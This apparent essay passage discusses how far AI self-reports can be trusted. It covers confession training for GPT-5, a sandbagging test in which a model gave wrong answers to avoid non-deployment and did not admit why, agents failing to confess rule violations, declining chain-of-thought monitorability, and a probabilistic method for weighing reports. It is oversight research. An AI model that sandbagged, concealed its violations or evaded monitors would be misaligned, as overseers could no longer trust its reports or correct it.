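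In a wider set of tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, a version of GPT-5 broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. Because that figure is a share of all cases, including those where the model followed its instructions, the share of violations it hid or overlooked is higher. That share would be about 9% if the model broke its instructions in 50% of cases, and 44% if it broke them in 10%.

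Nearly all of the missed confessions happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. This suggests that the model is usually willing to confess, but that confessions are unlikely to reveal mistakes it hasn't noticed. A payment agent that doesn't foresee the double charge will honestly confess to nothing. Its list of goals might include retrying failed charges but omit never charging anyone twice. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that confessions may not reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about. The judge has no record of what really happened, so training can't easily teach the model to confess faults that neither the model nor the judge can see.

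The follow-up by Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it much more likely to say so plainly and less likely to say it was unsure. An apparent exception was a test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly) in which the model had been told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. It often admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay below the limit. An investigator could have found the wrong answers from the record, but perhaps only the model could have explained why it gave them.

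Other projects have varied the method. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in a small set of extra weights that are switched off while the model does its normal work, so training the reporter can't change how the model behaves. The same paper describes an earlier method that trained models to admit factual mistakes. Those models then became more likely to admit hidden aims too. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior* (2026), Lee, Chen and Korbak trained agents to report their misconduct as it happens, without being asked.

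Barak and colleagues have not settled whether confessions use self-knowledge. A model confessing in the same session has access to the internal activity behind its answer, including reasoning it never wrote down. But it can also reread its answer and look for faults, as any reviewer could. Barak and colleagues propose checking whether a model's confessions are more accurate for its own transcripts than for another model's. If its confessions are no more accurate for its own, the company might do better with a different reviewer, because a model reviewing its own turn is subject to self-attribution bias.

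### Self-rating and written reasoning in current practice

AI companies already use their own models to measure work those models have done. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL4, Claude "leads" the work, completing most of the task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. Anthropic put the share of work Claude leads at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February, based on Slack messages and other internal records. Anthropic's post on measuring the pace of AI development says its models made the ratings.

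Unlike an agent asked what it remembers, the rater works from records that people can also read. Access is therefore less of a problem, but the rater might give Claude too much credit or miss human contributions that never reached Slack. If the same rater scored both months, it can't have wrongly credited Claude with leading even 5% of other work in February, because the figure for that month was below 1%. But errors may have become more common since then, because more work now falls near the boundary between collaborating and leading.

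Anthropic could check the index by having people rate a random sample of the work without seeing Claude's ratings. With a sample of 400, the margin of error on a share of 26% would be about four percentage points. A second AI rater would be cheaper but less convincing. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) warns that agreement between a model's self-report and a model judge's rating is not evidence that either matches human judgment. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its employees, which would put them in a good position to do the check.

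A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts, can also show overseers a motive that the final answer leaves out. Investigators can compare it with the model's confession. It isn't strictly a self-audit, because the model writes it to do the task, not to inform an overseer.

Models' reasoning is becoming a less dependable source of information. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, says the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's and less likely to contain incriminating information. Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall, and the findings about evasion come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to avoid detection. However, the model's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, also reports a decline in monitorability in OpenAI's standard evaluations. The Stack's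 *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as calling the decline "substantial".

Astra uses looped transformers, which run activity through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more reasoning without writing it down. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique so far that people can't follow a model's reasoning at all.

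Confessions could become more important if this happens, since OpenAI found that they still worked when the model wrote no reasoning before its answer. But they would become harder to check. If a model's reasoning shows that it decided to skip a test, an investigator can see whether it confessed to skipping it. Without that reasoning, the investigator can compare the confession only with the model's actions, which may not show why it acted. OpenAI's published results on confessions come from a version of GPT-5, so they don't establish how honestly Astra would confess.

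### Evidence, a lead or neither

A self-audit counts as evidence if it should change an overseer's beliefs by a known amount. It is a lead if it tells investigators where to look but they need something else to confirm what they find. How much a report should change an overseer's mind depends on how often the model would make the same report if the facts were different:

$$\frac{P(\text{violation}\mid\text{report})}{P(\text{no violation}\mid\text{report})}=\frac{P(\text{violation})}{P(\text{no violation})}\times\frac{P(\text{report}\mid\text{violation})}{P(\text{report}\mid\text{no violation})}$$

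Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 20% of its tasks and fails to confess in 4.4% of all tasks, so it confesses to 78% of its violations. Suppose it also confesses falsely in 2% of the tasks where it broke no rule. Both a confession and the absence of one would then be useful evidence, since a confession would raise the probability of a violation from 20% to 91%, and the absence of one would lower it to about 5%.

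A clean report would be much less useful for a fault like the double charge. If the agent never notices such faults, it will report nothing whether or not one has occurred, so the last fraction in the formula is 1 and the overseer learns nothing from the report. The overall figures don't show this because they combine violations the agent knew about with ones it didn't.

Based on present results, a model's admission of a specific act is a good lead, because investigators can check it against the code or the log. If a model trained to confess reports no violations, that is some evidence that it didn't knowingly break a rule, at least in situations like the ones its developers tested, but not that its work is sound. A model's general claim to be misaligned is worth investigating, but a general claim to be aligned should count for very little. A model's explanation of its motives is at most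 a lead, since models invent reasons even for words that someone else inserted into their responses.

A company could find out whether its own agent's reports deserve more weight by collecting sessions in which independent records show what the agent did. The sessions should include deliberate violations, honest mistakes and clean work, and the company should ask for the same report in each. Comparing sessions that differ only in the violation would test whether the facts cause the reports. Varying what the agent is told will happen if it admits something would test its willingness to do so. The company would also give the same transcripts to a different model, because the agent's report adds to ordinary review only if it reveals facts that the other model misses.

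If the agent admitted its violations and rarely confessed falsely, whatever the stakes, its reports could serve as evidence about the kinds of violation tested. The company would need a large sample. If the agent admitted all of 300 violations, the true share it fails to admit would probably be below 1%, but admitting 30 out of 30 would be compatible with a share of nearly 10%. If its admissions were usually correct but it reported clean work at least as often after some kind of violation as after clean work, the company should use the admissions as leads and ignore the clean reports for that kind of violation. If its reports didn't depend on what it had done, the company couldn't use them as evidence or as leads. The company would also have to repeat the test after any substantial fine-tuning, because the training data can determine whether a harmful model admits to being harmful.
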